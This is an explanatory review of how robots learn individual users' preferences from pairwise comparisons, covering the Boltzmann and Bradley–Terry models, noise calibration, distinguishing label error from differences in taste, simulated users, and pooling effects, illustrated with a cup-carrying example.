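# Learning robot users' noisy and context-dependent preferences with little per-user calibration

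## How does a robot learn what a person wants from comparisons?

Preference-based reward learning methods estimate what a person wants from a robot by asking that person to judge its behaviour. Usually, the robot shows two motions, live or on video, and the person picks the better one. From a series of these answers, an algorithm estimates a reward function, which scores every motion the robot could make. The robot then plans motions that score well, or trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to produce them. Developers of large language models use much the same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern form to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011.

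An engineer could write the reward function by hand instead, but hand-written rules tend to have loopholes. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. A person could also demonstrate the task, but this is awkward with an arm that has many joints, and people do not always demonstrate the behavior they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites driving research in which people preferred an autonomous car that drove more timidly than they did.

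Choosing between two motions is much easier for a person than steering a robot arm, but each choice gives the robot at most one bit of information, so it needs many of them. People also differ in what they want, want different things in different situations, and make mistakes when they answer. A robot that goes from one user to the next therefore has to learn a good deal about each of them, from people who don't expect to spend hours answering questions. A fairly short calculation gives the number of answers it needs.

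### Scoring a motion

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one robot motion, or in a segment of one. Raw joint angles say little about whether a person will like a motion, so designers describe each trajectory by a handful of features: measurable aspects such as its distance from a laptop. If φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for trajectory ξ, the standard reward function is a weighted sum,

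R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ),

where each entry of w says how much the user cares about the matching feature. Bıyık and colleagues take the features as given, so the weights are all that the robot has to learn. They also cap the length of the weight vector at 1, because otherwise the scores have no fixed scale. The linear form is a crude picture of human wishes. Its attraction is economy, since a robot can estimate two or five weights from far fewer answers than the thousands of parameters in a neural network.

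For example, a robot might carry a cup past an open laptop by one of two paths. Each path is described by its clearance from the laptop and its speed, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Path A is slow and stays far from the laptop, with features (0.9, 0.2). Path B is fast and passes close to it, with features (0.3, 0.9). A careful user has weights (0.7, 0.3), so A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and B scores 0.48. A hurried user has weights (0.3, 0.7), so B scores higher, with 0.72 against 0.41 for A.

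### From scores to choices

If people always picked the path with the higher score, one answer would settle which of these two users the robot had in front of it. They don't, so the robot needs a model of how choices depend on scores. Nearly everybody uses the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). For two paths this gives

P(A) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))).

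The rationality coefficient is β. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the higher-scoring path more reliably. Dividing through by the numerator gives P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))), so the probability depends on the scores only through their difference.

| User | Weights (clearance, speed) | Score of A | Score of B | Picks A at β = 1 | Picks A at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
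| Careful | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Hurried | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

At β = 1, both users choose almost at random and are hard to tell apart, but at β = 10 they hardly ever agree.

With two options, the Boltzmann model is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise contests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives it by giving each item i a hidden positive strength p_i, so that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score then gives the formula above, with β = 1. Chess ratings are similar, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

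Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one justification for modeling people's choices with a Boltzmann distribution. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that fits this fact while assuming nothing else (the maximum-entropy distribution). A larger margin corresponds to a smaller β. This makes the model a sensible default when we know nothing more, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

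Unlike a flat error rate, the model correctly predicts that people make more mistakes on close calls. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Nobody can answer that reliably, and the formula gives each answer a probability near one half. But the model seems to underestimate mistakes on easy questions, because its predicted error rate approaches zero as the gap between the options widens, while real people still misclick and look away. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so even the most obvious question has a 5% error rate.

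Most work in this field still starts from the Bradley–Terry model, but there are alternatives. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* lists the Thurstonian model, which adds Gaussian noise to each option's reward, and models from behavioural economics that build in known human biases.

### Updating the estimate

The robot keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each weight vector that the user might have. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule:

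new belief in w ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief in w.

Suppose the robot starts out treating the careful and the hurried user as equally likely. It asks about the two paths, and the user answers "A". At β = 1, the probability that the user is careful rises to 0.552 / (0.552 + 0.423), or 0.57. At β = 10, the same answer raises it to 0.891 / (0.891 + 0.043), or 0.95.

At β = 1, the robot needs more answers than one would guess from those two numbers, because a careful user says "B" 45% of the time and each "B" undoes roughly what an "A" achieved. If the robot kept repeating this question, it would need about ninety answers on average to reach the confidence that a single "A" gives at β = 10. The question yields 0.62 bits of information at β = 10 and 0.012 bits at β = 1, out of a maximum of one bit.

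Real users' weights can vary continuously, so the belief has to cover a continuous range rather than two types of user. If a user makes no errors, each comparison divides that range in two, and the answer shows which part contains the user's weights. In the cup example, preferring A to B means that 0.6 times the clearance weight exceeds 0.7 times the speed weight. If the weights sum to 1, the clearance weight must then be above 0.54. Other pairs of paths divide the range at different points, so a well-chosen series of comparisons narrows down the user's weights. When answers are noisy, each one makes some weights less likely but rules none out. Computing the belief exactly is usually intractable, so Bıyık and colleagues represent it with a set of sampled weight vectors. Researchers who use neural networks mostly look for the single reward function that makes the observed answers most likely,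 instead of maintaining a full belief.

The update also treats each answer as depending only on the question and the user's weights. This assumption fails when a person gets bored after thirty questions or sticks to an earlier answer to be consistent.

### Other kinds of feedback

Comparisons are the simplest case, but the same formula applies to most of what people do around robots. Jeon and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as a choice, which requires knowing the set of options the person chose from and a mapping from each option to a trajectory that the reward function can score.

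For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories that the person could have shown. The formula stays the same except that the denominator now sums over all of them, which is why one demonstration can carry much more information than one comparison. For a correction, the options are all the pushes that the person could have given the arm, and each push maps to the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position. A good/bad label can also be treated as a choice, although it looks like a score. In some experiments, people praised or scolded a robot relative to what they had expected of it, so "good" maps to the path the robot took and "bad" maps to the path the person had expected. With an off switch, the person chooses between stopping the robot where it is and letting it carry on.

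The weak point is that we can observe the set of options only in a comparison. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may not be able to produce the smooth path they would like best. If the robot assumes they could, it will wrongly infer that they prefer the clumsy path they produced.

Researchers still build on this scheme. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to write down six kinds of feedback, ratings and corrections among them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies one set of weights and one β to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch alike. (The 2020 formulation had allowed a separate β for each piece of feedback.)

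### Where the method came from

Three papers from the 2010s shaped how robots learn from comparisons. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) let users gradually improve a robot's proposed path by picking a better one from a ranked list, moving the arm by hand, or dragging a point of the path on a screen. The feedback is "coactive" in that the user only has to supply a better path, not the best one. A few rounds over a few minutes were enough to train the robot on household and grocery-checkout tasks. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the system choose pairs to compare whose answers would rule out as many candidate weights as possible. In a driving simulator, this found the right reward faster than non-active questioning did. Christiano and colleagues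 (2017) dropped hand-made features and trained a neural network to predict reward from clips one to two seconds long. They used 700 human comparisons for each of a set of simulated robot tasks. Their contractors took three to five seconds on an average question, so 700 answers would take between 35 minutes and an hour. That is little time for teaching a simulated robot a new skill once, but it would be a lot to ask of every user of a household robot.

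### Three assumptions

The simplest version of the method assumes that everyone has the same reward function, that one constant β describes how reliably people answer, and that the reward does not depend on the situation.

Fitting a single reward function to everyone's answers is harmless when everyone judges by the same standard. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study each got a one- or two-sentence description of the task, which left little room for personal taste. A single function suits a kitchen robot less well, because its users may want different things. Suppose half the users in the cup example are careful, half are hurried, and all of them answer at β = 10. Together, they pick A 47% of the time. A robot that fits one linear reward to those answers, with β held at 10 and the weights summing to 1, gets weights of about (0.53, 0.47). It then scores A at 0.57 and B at 0.58,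 so it is practically indifferent between them, although none of its users is. More data of the same kind would make the robot's estimate more precise but leave it centered on the wrong weights.

There is some evidence that real users split like this. Bıyık's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, reports a simulated task in which a robot knocks a falling object towards one of two baskets. Some people wanted the far basket, with the near one as second best. Three people preferred the near one. Others preferred overshooting to landing in the near basket, because overshooting at least counted as an attempt at the far one. In a simulated driving experiment from the same thesis, users disagreed widely about keeping to the lane centre and staying away from the road's edge, but had very similar preferences about speed and avoiding collisions. So one reward function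 may work well for some features and badly for others.

A constant β causes problems when it is too high or too low for the user. Suppose the robot assumes β = 10 when its careful user answers at β = 1. A single "B", which this user gives 45% of the time, lowers the robot's belief in "careful" from 0.50 to 0.10, and the estimate changes sharply with every answer. If the robot instead assumes β = 1 and the user answers at β = 10, it discounts good answers and needs about fourteen of them, on average, to become as confident as one or two should have made it. Reliability can also differ between questions for reasons that a score gap does not capture. In the basket task, a fourth group of users had the same goals as the first, but the thesis reports much less confidence in their estimated preferences because they could not decide how to compare cases where the object fell between the baskets.

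The remaining assumption concerns context, meaning features of the situation that change what a user wants from the same task. One person may want path A when the cup is full and path B when it is empty. If the cup is full half the time and the robot does not register whether it is, the robot sees that person pick A in 47% of answers, the same as for the mixed crowd above. Similarly, according to Bıyık's thesis, drivers' preferences can switch with the traffic around them, and the switch looks like noise to an algorithm that fits one reward function. How often people switch is less clear. In the thesis, the two sets of weights fitted to each participant in a driving study did not differ significantly.

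Designers can sometimes handle context without changing the weights. Jain and colleagues wrote the score as w·φ(x, y), where y is the trajectory and x describes the surroundings, so a feature could respond to a sharp knife near a person or a heavy object above a fragile one. In the cup example, a feature for "clearance while the cup is full" would let one fixed set of weights cover both cases. This works as long as somebody thought of the feature beforehand. Jain and colleagues noted that preferences also vary between users, tasks and environments, and are hard to anticipate without knowing where the robot will be used.

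### What a new user has to supply

Per-user calibration is all the data that a robot must collect from a new user before it can serve that user well. The robot uses this data to estimate the user's preference (w in the linear model) and how reliably the user answers (β). Estimating β is called noise calibration, and designers often skip it by fixing β in advance instead of fitting it to each user.

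The robot has to estimate both the weights and β from the same answers, and different combinations can explain those answers equally well. Suppose a user compares the two cup paths many times and picks A 89% of the time. This fits the careful user with weights (0.7, 0.3) and β = 10, but it also fits a more cautious, less reliable user with weights (0.86, 0.14) and β = 5, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the score gap. Repeating the question can't distinguish these users. Comparing other pairs of paths with different trade-offs between clearance and speed can, but it requires the user to answer more questions.

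Measuring the noise in a user's answers can also take many more questions than learning their preference. With a careful user at β = 10, one or two answers are usually enough to tell that the user is careful rather than hurried. Confirming that β is 10 takes longer. Over twenty repetitions, a careful user would pick A about 18 times at β = 10 and about 11 times at β = 1, and with many fewer repetitions the two cases start to overlap. So a robot that tries to measure the noise may ask most of its questions after it could already have guessed the user's preference.

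## How do people's answers vary, and can error be told from taste?

When two people answer the same question differently, they may want different things (preference heterogeneity), or one of them may have given an answer that doesn't match their own preference (label noise). A robot should adapt to differences in preference and average out the noise, so it needs to tell them apart. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so the closest substitute is to ask people the same question again and count how often their answer stays the same.

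### How often people repeat themselves

de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, came close to doing this with robots. They had 31 people compare pairs of simulated drives by a small robot past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in a virtual reality headset, in a top-down video and in a first-person video, all within about an hour. Between any two of these formats, participants picked the same drive in 67% to 69% of cases, where coin flips would give 50%. Nobody judged a pair twice in the same format, so we can't tell how many of the changed answers came from the format and how many from plain inconsistency.

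A study of chatbots found almost the same figure without changing the format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer only slightly better, they repeated 17 of 29 choices (59%), which leaves 34 of 46 (74%) for the rest. The sample is very small and the study tested chatbot answers rather than robot motion, but the similar figures make it plausible that much of the disagreement in the robot study was ordinary inconsistency.

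Suppose every answer has the same chance e of missing the option the person prefers, independently of earlier answers. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so 68% agreement means (1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, which gives an error rate of e = 0.20. In Boltzmann terms, β times the score gap is about 1.4. But agreement would also be 68% if people answered 36% of the questions without error and tossed a coin on the other 64%. The gap between clear and slight preferences in the chatbot study suggests that people's actual behavior is somewhere between these two cases.

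*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) checked how consistently people chose what a robot should do in everyday scenes. Ten participants each went through 1,800 scenes and ticked the actions they liked best out of five, and 20 of the scenes came up twice without warning. The benchmark weights each participant by the share of tick-or-no-tick decisions that stayed the same when a scene was repeated. Participants ticked 2.24 actions on average, and someone ticking at random at that rate would keep about 51% of their decisions, so the share should be compared with that baseline. Giving consistent people more influence makes sense if inconsistency is error, but less sense if a person liked several actions about equally.

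### How often two people agree

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple, 2024) reports the largest data set on agreement, with judgements from 2,033 people in 46 countries. Participants watched pairs of clips of a simulated two-legged figure and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each pair. Fleiss' κ measures their agreement, from 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict to 1 when they always agree. It was about 0.1 in the first round, before the figure had learned anything about its task, and 0.45 in the last.

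The low early values probably have little to do with taste. Everyone had the same written description of the task, and it is hard to say which of two flailing figures walks better. The platform never let anyone judge the same pair twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement came from people who would have answered differently the second time.

Every action on offer in the RobotEQ scenes was socially acceptable, so choices could depend more on taste. The best model with no information about the individual scored 73% at predicting one participant's choices and 58% at predicting another's. Zhang and colleagues had picked the ten of twenty volunteers whose questionnaire answers differed most, so a random group might vary less. It is also easier for a model to score well on people who tick many actions. The spread in scores is therefore weak evidence that tastes differ, and it would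 be stronger alongside each person's repeat rate.

### What changes an answer

Some of the variation follows a pattern. When participants in de Heuvel and colleagues' study changed their answer between formats, they tended to favour shorter, straighter drives when using a screen and more distance from the person when using a headset. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, because they had not controlled how the two drives in a pair differed. However, they trained a separate policy on each format's answers, and the average minimum distance from the person was 1.33 metres for the policy trained on headset answers and 1.20 metres for the one trained on answers to top-down videos. A user who calibrates a robot on a screen may therefore teach it to come closer than they would like.

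The order in which people see robots may also affect their ratings. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), people gave the first robot they saw an average overall rating of 3.86 and the second 3.35. The ratings varied a lot, and the study was about something else and noted the difference only as a possible confounder, so it is more a reason to control for order than evidence of an order effect.

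*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the timing of the question changed people's answers. In a virtual workshop, 44 people sorted crates while a robot fetched and carried for them, and they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept enough distance from others. The system prompted 21 of them at every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened the feedback form whenever they wanted.

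Prompted participants answered more often than unprompted ones (9.2 times on average, against 5.2), and more of their answers were positive (93%, against 78%). Yet the unprompted answers better reflected the feelings of safety that people reported in a questionnaire afterwards. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the prompts drew polite answers because they came just as the robot finished a job. They also suggest that the wording played a part. The robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was technically "sufficient" even when it felt too close. Waiting for unprompted feedback has a drawback, though, because a robot can't tell whether a silent user is content or busy. The researchers had to drop four further participants who gave no feedback at all.

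Fatigue limits how many answers a robot can get. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, stopped its comparison task after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then, participants were severely tired and had completed about 41 comparisons, at roughly 44 seconds each. This is around ten times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed for a one- or two-second clip. One participant's exhaustion raised their workload ratings for the next method they tried.

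There is less direct evidence on trust. The closest is *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which reports a human study where people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions shifted those beliefs. Somebody who thinks a robot arm is clumsy may want it to keep well away from the laptop, and may stop caring after a week without accidents. Neither answer is a mistake, but a robot that assumes fixed preferences will treat the change as noise.

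Most of these numbers come from small studies. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 robot-learning studies with real participants from 2020 to 2025, and half were pilots with fewer than 25 people. The few larger ones did not recruit the kinds of people who would use the robots.

### Simulated users

User studies are expensive and complicated, so researchers often use synthetic feedback instead, according to a workshop paper by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues. A simulated user is a program that answers questions from a known reward function. In its simplest form, it never errs. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, gave simulated users human-like failings to make them more realistic. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy answers, restates these failings as separate types of simulated user.

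| Type | Rule | Human behaviour it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses according to the Boltzmann model with a set β | General unreliability, worst on close calls |
| Myopic | Multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(H−t), where H is the length of the clip | Remembering the end of a clip best |
| Mistake | Gives the opposite answer with probability ε | Slips, on easy and hard questions alike |
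| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold | Seeing nothing worth choosing |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals differ by less than a threshold | Being unable to see a difference |

The myopic type can almost ignore the early steps of a clip. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the first step counts for 0.6% as much as the last. All five types base their answers on one fixed reward function, and none includes fatigue, a bias toward the first option shown, or differences in taste between users. Testing a method on them therefore shows how well it handles errors, but gives very little evidence of how well it handles people who disagree with each other.

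Metcalf and colleagues compared the error-free simulated user with their crowd. For each task, they trained one policy on the crowd's majority answers and another on the simulated answers, with 100 pairs in each of ten rounds. They scored both against a third policy trained directly on the task's reward function, so a score of 1 means a policy did as well as the third.

| Average score | Stand | Walk | Run |
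|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, after one round | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Simulated, after one round | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Crowd, after the last round | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Simulated, after the last round | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round, policies trained on the crowd's answers were ahead of those trained on the simulated user's, although the crowd and the simulated user had given the same answer on only 58% (run) to 75% (walk) of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people called ties when neither clip was any good, whereas the simulated user always picked a winner. The two kinds of policy then stayed close until the last round, after which the crowd's fell behind, even though people agreed with each other most in that round. Training only on the pairs with the highest agreement did not reliably help either, since a random selection of pairs did better for standing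 and walking.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated users are an acceptable substitute for people while a method is being developed, but that findings about final performance may not carry over to people. However, they scored every policy with the same reward function that had produced the simulated answers. This favors the simulated user, and a policy that people liked better could still score lower.

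In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the true score displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them chose the lower-scoring clip. A benchmark would count those answers as errors, but the volunteers gave them because a high-scoring motion can look clumsy or indirect to a person.

The other complication has the opposite effect. Each crowd answer was the majority of up to fifty votes, while a household robot has only one voter. If each voter is right 60% of the time and errs independently, a majority vote of fifty is right about 90% of the time.

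The least trustworthy figure for per-user calibration is the number of answers a method needs. If a person errs 20% of the time, as the repeat rates above suggest, even a well-chosen question yields only 0.28 bits instead of the maximum of one. A method that needs 20 answers from an error-free simulated user, and relies on each being worth a full bit, would then need at least about 70 from a real user. Simulating users with a realistic β narrows the gap, but only if someone has measured which values are realistic.

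### Two explanations for the same 55%

Suppose a robot company pools its users' answers about the two cup paths and finds that 55% favour path A. The users might all want the same thing and barely be able to tell the paths apart. The Boltzmann model gives 55% when β times the score gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Alternatively, the users might make no errors, with 55% of them careful and preferring path A, and 45% hurried and preferring path B. The pooled answers would be the same in both cases, and so would the reward function that an algorithm fits to them. But in the first case the robot may as well use either path for everyone, while in the second it should treat the two groups differently.

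Asking everybody the same question twice separates these cases. Users who all pick A with probability 0.55 repeat their answer with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, while users who make no errors always repeat theirs. Ten people are usually enough, since the chance that ten noisy users all repeat their answers is about one in 900.

Real populations will have both errors and differences, and the repeat rate then shows roughly how much of each. If everybody has the same error rate, each row of this table produces 55% for A:

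| Errors per answer | Share of users who truly prefer A | Share who repeat their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 100% |
| 20% | 58% | 68% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 58% |
| 45% | 100% | 50.5% |

If we assume that all users err equally often, then with a repeat rate of 68% we would conclude that 58% prefer A, 42% prefer B, and each errs a fifth of the time. Nobody has checked that assumption, and the same figures would arise if 23% of users always picked A, 13% always picked B, and 64% had no preference and chose at random. Asking each user twice can't separate these two explanations, but asking four times can, because 15% of users would give each answer twice under the first explanation and 24% under the second. About 150 users would usually be enough to show the difference.

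The economics paper *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) has a related result for people who share one ranking of the options but differ in how much of it they act on. With data from several choice occasions, an analyst can also identify the parameters that describe random behaviour.

The obvious weakness is that people remember their answers. Suppose all users are the noisy type, but 60% of them recognise the question and repeat their old answer to be consistent. The repeat rate then rises from 50.5% to 80%. The same arithmetic as in the table would suggest a 56–44 split in taste with 11% errors, even though everyone wants the same thing.

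Researchers can hide the repeated questions among many others, as Zhang and colleagues did, or wait three days before repeating them, as in the chatbot study. But if people's preferences shift during the wait, or the cup is full on Monday and empty on Thursday, a changed answer looks like an error. Swapping the order of the two paths makes the repeat harder to recognise and catches people who always choose whichever comes first, who would otherwise look perfectly reliable.

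A robot can also avoid repeats by asking about other pairs of paths with a similar trade-off. A user who values clearance over speed should keep choosing clearance, and this consistency is much harder to fake by remembering earlier answers. But the test only works if the robot's features capture what the user considers. Otherwise, a user who has a good reason to choose differently the second time will look inconsistent.

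Despite these weaknesses, repeated questions may be the best check available. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how a company can monitor the people who label its chatbot data, and compares asking them a question again with checking their answers against an expert's. In its theoretical analysis, asking again works better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when opinion on the questions is split nearly evenly. This makes sense, because when opinion is split 55–45, a careful labeller will disagree with the expert almost as often as a careless one.

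### What pooling does

Now suppose we know that the 55% is a matter of taste. The 55% who prefer A do so by only 0.1 on the reward scale, and the 45% who prefer B do so by 1.0. If nobody makes errors, the majority answer is A. But the average reward favours B by 0.45 × 1.0 − 0.55 × 0.1, or 0.395. Error-free answers contain no trace of this, since a person who slightly prefers A and one who would be furious about B both just answer "A". (Comparing strengths of preference also assumes that 0.1 means the same for everyone. Whether a robot should go by the majority or by the average is a choice of welfare criterion, and no amount of data will settle it.)

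Errors help the pooled answers reflect how strongly people prefer each option, because people with a weak preference make more of them. At β = 10, the slight majority who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the others almost never do, so A gets 40% of the pooled answers and loses. A wins the vote only when β is above about 23. Errors help in this way only if everybody has the same β, because people who strongly prefer A but answer carelessly can look the same as people with a weak preference.

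With more than two options, pooling people's answers can rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this for a single reward function fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, assuming unlimited answers, equally frequent pairs and no restrictions on the function's shape. The result holds even when answers depend on what they call hidden context, meaning factors the algorithm can't see, such as who is answering.

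This makes the ranking of A and B depend on other paths. Suppose the robot also asks about path C, which is slow and close to the laptop, so everybody ranks it last. A beats B 55% of the time and C every time, for an average of 77.5%. B averages 72.5%, so A comes first. But if the 45% who prefer B claimed to like A less than C, A's average would fall to 55% and B would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know this have a reason to misreport their preferences. I think the choice of questions is a bigger worry, because B would also win if those 45% honestly liked A less than C. A designer can therefore change whether A or B comes first by including a question about a path that nobody wants.

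Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can recover the average reward in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that ordinary fitting ranks the options correctly when the hidden influences are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Random lapses of attention might meet that condition, but differences in taste usually won't, because people who value speed rate fast paths higher than the average person does and slow paths lower.

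Pooled comparisons may not even reveal what types of user there are. For example, each person might compare just one pair of paths out of three, A, B and C. In one population, half the users rank the paths A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, as it would if everyone answered at random. Yet the acceptable compromise is path B in the first population and path C in the second.

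Asking each person to rank all three paths would show the difference immediately. Chidambaram and colleagues make the general point that two-way comparisons can be insufficient to identify unobserved types, whereas rankings of three or more options can be enough. Linking several comparisons from the same person also helps, and this is automatic for a robot with one owner.

Designers can at least detect that some context is missing. Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates a range of rewards for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on chatbot comparisons in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in reward when they trained on each set alone, but 53% when they mixed the two without marking which comparisons came from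 which. However, their definition of hidden context includes random errors as well as differences between people, so a wide range gives designers a reason to look more closely but doesn't show whether the cause is error or taste.

### Errors with a pattern

Repeating a question only catches errors that vary from one answer to the next. A user who always judges a motion by its last second will give the same answer every time, so the robot will mistake the effect of a short memory for a firm preference.

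Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that nobody can infer a person's preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how rational that person is. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves each predicted answer unchanged. A careful user who dislikes close, fast passes (β = 10) is therefore indistinguishable from one who loves them but reliably picks the opposite of what they want (β = −10). Collecting more answers won't tell the two apart, and neither will preferring the simpler explanation, because the explanations differ only in their signs.

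A designer can reasonably assume that people mostly choose what they like, and can check this with questions whose answers are obvious, such as whether the robot should spill coffee on the laptop. I find this a convincing reason to dismiss the second account in the extreme case, but not for the user with the short memory, who would easily answer such questions correctly. To find out whether that user really cares most about how a motion ends, the robot would need different evidence, such as whether they interrupt it halfway through.

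Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found that tiny errors in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under some reasonable conditions, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The Boltzmann formula illustrates both cases. Raising the probability of choosing A from 55% to 56% raises the inferred value of β times the score gap from 0.20 to 0.24. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% raises the inferred value from 4.6 to 6.9, and at 100% the value is infinite.

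Suppose, for example, that the true score gap is 0.6 and the user answers at β = 10 but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. A robot that uses the correct β but ignores these slips will infer a gap of only 0.29. Allowing for a fixed rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes most of this error without any extra questions. Even a rough guess at the slip rate is usually better than assuming no slips.

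Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a person with systematic biases can be more informative than a perfectly rational one, if the robot models the biases correctly. Suppose a user picks whichever path the robot shows first unless the other is better by more than 0.2, and the robot shows paths A and B in both orders. If the user picks A both times, A must be better by more than 0.2, which puts the clearance weight above 0.69 (with weights that sum to 1). The same choices from a perfectly rational user would only show that the weight is above 0.54. If the biased user picks the first path each time, the robot learns that the two paths are within 0.2 of each other, which it could not learn from a rational user's choices.

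But the robot has to know about the bias and its size. A robot that assumes random noise would conclude that the same user, who picked A once and B once, was guessing. Chan, Critch and Dragan found that mistaking a systematic bias for noise can be so harmful that the robot would do better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess. Measuring the bias also requires asking questions, and the next user's bias may well differ from the 0.2 in this example.

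## How much does it help to measure each user's noise?

A robot can try to measure how reliably a user answers instead of guessing. Comparisons only reveal β multiplied by the reward gap, so researchers usually give the user a reward function, such as a list of how many points each colour of tile is worth, and ask them to answer as if it were their own. The researchers then know the reward gap in every question, which leaves β as the only unknown.

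### Fitting β to a known reward

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use this procedure to find out whether measuring β is worth the trouble. They pick the β that makes the user's calibration answers most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate):

β̂ = argmax over β of Σ ln P(cᵢ | r′, β),

where cᵢ is the user's i-th answer and r′ is the reward function they were told to adopt. At the best β, the options that the user picked have the same average reward as the Boltzmann model predicts.

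In the cup example, a researcher could assign the careful user's weights to somebody, so that path A is better by 0.21. If that person picks A in 18 of 20 repetitions, the estimate of β is ln(18/2)/0.21, or about 10.5. It would be 8.3 with 17 picks and 14 with 19. With 20 the estimate is infinite, and about one in ten users whose true β is 10 will pick A all 20 times by luck. A designer therefore needs to cap the estimate, or start from a reasonable guess and adjust it using the answers.

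Even with ideal reward gaps, estimating β from twenty comparisons leaves a standard error of about a third of its value. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about 230 comparisons. A robot rarely needs to know β that precisely.

### Gridworld tests

Ghosal and colleagues first tried this with simulated users in a grid of 10 by 10 coloured tiles, where a reward function gives each of four colours a value. Each user gave 20 answers for calibration, five for each of four random reward functions, and then five more for the reward function that the robot had to learn.

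They ran the test separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the user chooses where to halt the robot along its planned path. They measured regret, which is 0 if the robot acts as well as if it knew the true reward and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. They compared three robots: one that fitted β, one that always assumed β = 1, and one that knew the true value.

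Fitting β reduced regret considerably when users were noisier than β = 1 implies, and did about as well as knowing the true β. Assuming β = 1 did little harm when users were more reliable than that. The estimated weights were less accurate, but the robot mostly chose equally good routes.

### Why overestimating is worse

The cup example shows where this asymmetry comes from. Suppose the robot thinks its user is equally likely to be careful or hurried. The user is careful but answers "B" by mistake.

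| Assumed β | Belief in "careful" after a correct "A" | Belief in "careful" after a mistaken "B" | Average answers to reach 0.95 if the true β is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.44 | about 14 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 4 or 5 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 or 2 |

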